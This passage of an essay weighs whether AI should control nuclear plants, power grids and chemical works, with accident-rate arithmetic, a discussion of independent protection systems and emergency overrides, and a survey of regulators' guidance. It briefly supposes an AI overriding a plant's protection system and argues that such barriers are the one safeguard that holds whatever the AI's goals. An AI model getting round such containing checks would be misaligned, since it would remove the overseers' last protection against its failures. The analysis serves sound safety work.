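The company would presumably withdraw the AI after an accident or two. If it always did so after the first, the AI would cause an average of about 0.02 accidents in ten years, compared with 0.1 for human crews. Being able to return to human crews turns a near tie into a clear advantage for the AI. But the advantage holds only if the crews can still run the plants and the accidents happen one at a time. A fault that appeared only in a continental heatwave could cause accidents at dozens of plants in the same week.

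Now suppose every plant also has a protection system that is independent of its controller and fails once in 1,000 demands. The accident rates above then become the rates at which the controller puts the plant in danger.

| Controller | Accidents across the fleet without separate protection | With independent protection |
|---|---|---|
| Human crews | One in 100 years | One in 100,000 years |
| AI with a right model | One in 1,000 years | One in a million years |
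| AI with a wrong model | One a year | One in 1,000 years |
| AI on average | One in 91 years | One in 91,000 years |

Protection improves every row equally, so the crews and the AI remain almost tied. But the worst case is now one accident in 1,000 years, a tenth of the crews' rate without protection, so the company can tolerate being wrong about the AI.

That result depends on the protection system being independent of the AI. Suppose that in a tenth of the cases where the AI's model is wrong, the protection system relies on the same mistaken assumption and always fails. The AI's average accident rate then rises to about one in 1,000 years, roughly 100 times the rate with human crews. This comparison is a little unfair, since people can also share mistakes with their protection systems, as they did at Chernobyl. Still, the company would gain more by looking for shared assumptions than by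 making the AI slightly better.

In the same calculation, the AI without protection has the better average only if the chance of a wrong model is below about 0.9 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance, and the three regulators say that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system.

### Emergencies and the override

How much authority an AI needs in an emergency depends largely on the time available. At Three Mile Island the crew had more than an hour to find the open valve, and at Fukushima the cores melted over several days. In both accidents, people would have had time to consider an AI's advice. In the Iberian blackout people had 78 seconds, which was too short for debate, and the simple automatic responses were wrong. The case for letting an AI act alone is strongest in emergencies like this, which are too fast for people and too complicated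 for simple devices. A guard is also hardest to build for these emergencies, because nobody knows in advance which states are recoverable.

An owner can limit the risk by letting the AI start safety measures, such as a shutdown or extra cooling, but not prevent them. At Three Mile Island, a rule that nobody could reduce the emergency water until the readings showed the core was covered would have prevented the crew's worst mistake. This approach will cause some unnecessary shutdowns, and such a rule can occasionally be wrong, as when too much cold water strains a hot vessel. The approach also helps little on a power grid, which has no safe shutdown.

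Letting an AI override the protection system could help when the system is wrong, as Chernobyl's was, but the AI would have to be extraordinarily accurate to do more good than harm. Suppose that shutting down is the wrong response to one demand in 10,000, and that the AI always recognises those cases but also mistakes one in 1,000 of the other demands for such a case. In a million demands, it would override the system correctly 100 times and wrongly about 1,000 times, so about 10 of every 11 overrides would block a shutdown the plant needed.

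A more accurate AI would do better, but the owner would have to establish its accuracy from events that almost never happen. Letting the AI override the protection system would also remove the one barrier that works whatever the AI's goals are. If the AI finds a real fault in that system, it can report the fault, and engineers can spend months checking the claim and changing the equipment. Chernobyl's designers could have fixed the control rods this way, since the graphite in them was there long before the accident.

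### What regulators ask for now

In a paper that is neither a requirement nor official guidance, the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) sort AI systems by how much they do without people and how serious a failure would be. The most difficult group combines high autonomy with serious consequences, and the regulators' example is AI that optimises control and protection. People may not be able to check its output in time, so either the AI has to work or something more robust has to contain its failures. To contain them, the regulators recommend using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI. They doubt that testing alone can provide significant assurance for most AI systems, and accept that some failures would be so serious that an owner would find it very hard to justify using AI.

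The IAEA report isn't binding either, and doesn't represent a consensus of the agency's member states. It defines five levels, from no AI to machine decisions with no human intervention. Techniques de l'Ingénieur claims the report never presents AI as an autonomous technology, but the report's gradual route can end in full autonomy. The report is unclear about reactor control. It says strict limits should keep a reactor-control AI from making decisions that could cause a meltdown, but the same page says owners should isolate AI from safety-critical systems "such as reactor control". The first passage would allow AI to do routine regulation within limits, while the second appears to rule it out.

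Nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance in December 2025 that covers any machinery under computer control. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to ordinary automation. They prefer designs that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the plant's network. Such designs suit an AI that only gives advice, because one that operates valves must be able to send commands into the network.

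The European Union's AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, it treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical works aren't on that list. Developers must document such systems, make them robust and report serious incidents, and competent people must be able to oversee them. The Act allows fully automated operation, but where appropriate it requires built-in limits that the system can't override.

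These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, reports that a July amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Those for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, on 2 August 2028. A plant owner could therefore install a high-risk system before the duties apply. Even afterwards, the requirement for competent overseers will be hard to meet if nobody can follow the system's reasoning.

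The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is preparing a new AI strategy. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the NRC's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wants the agency to understand what a plant's AI does, what evidence supports it and how it could fail, rather than decide whether AI is good or bad.

### Plants that no controller should run

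Perrow would have objected to choosing a controller for a plant before asking whether the plant should exist. At the end of *Normal Accidents*, he compared the harm various technologies could do with the cost of replacing them. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, restrict others, such as some kinds of shipping, and tolerate and improve the rest, including chemical plants and aircraft. He thought a nuclear accident could do so much harm that no improvement in management could justify the plants.

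A better controller solves only part of the problem, because it makes accidents rarer but not smaller. It could also encourage companies to build more plants. If an AI cut the accident rate at each plant to a tenth and companies then built ten times as many plants, there would be as many accidents as before. But closing a nuclear plant can also cause deaths. Coal smoke has killed far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear accidents have, so abandoning reactors saves lives only if something cleaner than coal replaces them.

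Owners can sometimes remove a hazard without closing the plant. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in the 1970s that companies should store less of anything that could kill people if it leaked. In 1984 about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. The factory used the chemical only as an intermediate, and could have made it in small amounts as needed. Several companies cut their stocks of such chemicals after the disaster, which lowered the risk whoever or whatever was running the plant. The owner of a large dam can't do the same, because the dam is useful only with the water behind it.
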